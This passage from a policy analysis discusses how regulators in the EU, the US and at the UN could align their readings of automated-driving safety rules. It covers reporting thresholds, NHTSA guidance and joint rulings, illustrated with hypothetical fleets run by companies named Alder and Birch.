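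SAE has also opposed a broad reading of another reporting duty, which applies when an ADS needs to reach a "mitigated risk condition", such as a stop on the hard shoulder, but fails to. SAE's *ADS* (2026) argues that the regulation doesn't require a report when the vehicle stops but chooses an unsafe place, because the text doesn't define an unsafe place. A revised draft in July removed the passages on where the vehicle stops. The drafters agreed to return in the next phase to cases where the chosen place might have contributed to a collision. Until they do, if one of Birch's shuttles regularly stopped on tram tracks, Birch could reasonably conclude that this duty didn't apply.

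Even the number of reports can mislead. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of another proposal, some repeated breaches of the driving requirements can also reveal an unreasonable risk, and one report would then cover both the breaches and the risk. If Alder files one report and Birch files two about the same sort of problem, their totals differ even though their problems don't, so authorities would do better to compare incidents than report counts.

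### The United States

The United States has no approval authorities for vehicles, so it avoids disagreements between them. Under self-certification, nobody would have to recognise a foreign verdict, but Alder and Birch would each interpret the federal rules for themselves. This only moves the problem from authorities to companies, and there can be as many interpretations as there are companies.

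NHTSA is preparing new guidance on automated driving, which it last issued in 2017. *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* explains that the agency will publish draft chapters one at a time, invite comments on each and then combine them. NHTSA opened the consultation on 31 July 2026, and comments close a year later unless it extends the period. The 15 possible chapters include safety cases, safety management systems, testing methods, and behaviour around emergency responders.

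The guidance will be voluntary, but it could bring companies' readings of the rule closer together, especially if it includes worked examples, because engineers who want to do a good job often look for an official text to follow. No approval authority would ask a company why it ignored the guidance, whereas an EU manufacturer that departs from the interpretation document has to convince one before it can sell a vehicle.

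A binding American rule could come from the global regulation. The US representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country intended to publish the draft for public comment. The draft might be difficult to turn into a federal standard, because federal standards must be objective and a safety case is largely a matter of judgement. If the rule kept self-certification, each manufacturer would still judge its own safety case, so the United States could adopt the same text as Europe but allow more variation in how it is applied.

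### What numbers, guidance and shared rulings can align

Regulators mainly align readings of a rule by writing more detail into the binding text, publishing voluntary guidance, or deciding individual cases jointly. The autumn sun example shows how differently these methods work.

A binding rule might require a report whenever late detections over 100,000 hours reach twice the predicted number. Alder and Birch each predict 10, so their threshold would be 20. A fleet whose true rate was still 10 would reach it by chance only about 0.3% of the time, while one whose rate had tripled would reach it about 98% of the time. Two authorities applying this rule to the same data would have little room to disagree. But the companies supply the predictions, so Birch could double its threshold to 40 by predicting 20 late detections instead. To align the companies as well, the rule would also have to specify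 how to make the prediction.

Binding detail is also slow to correct. The global regulation took roughly ten years to finalise, according to Sidley, and the first amendments are still more than a year away. Binding detail therefore suits matters that are easy to measure and unlikely to change, such as when a reporting period starts or how far a car may exceed the speed limit. China has gone further in setting binding detail, with its mandatory tests. Its representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the global draft but add more detailed provisions.

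Guidance can include the autumn sun example, with the calculation and a recommended answer. Drafters can revise guidance faster than a regulation, and a company with an unusual vehicle can explain why the example doesn't fit. Guidance works best for specifying which figures to report as evidence, over what period, and with what explanation. It can't make a reluctant authority ask for more. If it allows several approaches without ranking them, as the draft does for the competent and careful driver, verdicts may vary as much as before.

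Joint rulings could address whether a particular body of evidence is enough, which the other two leave open. Several authorities might review Birch's file, with commercial details removed, and publish a finding that the tripled rate was reportable even though the estimated injuries stayed within the limit. Other authorities could then compare similar cases with that finding. The workshop on implementation could start doing this now, at least informally.

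The EU's coming vote on Tesla is a kind of joint ruling, and it shows the weaknesses of that approach. Countries will have taken at least eight months to reach a common decision on one system, and other manufacturers would learn little from a yes or no unless the committee also explained which evidence had persuaded it. Early rulings also have too much influence. If the first published case accepted 100 track runs as enough testing for a hidden pedestrian, later companies would ask for the same treatment, and a lenient ruling could spread across Europe faster than a disagreement would have. Publishing the minority's objections with each ruling would make it easier for a later panel to decide differently.
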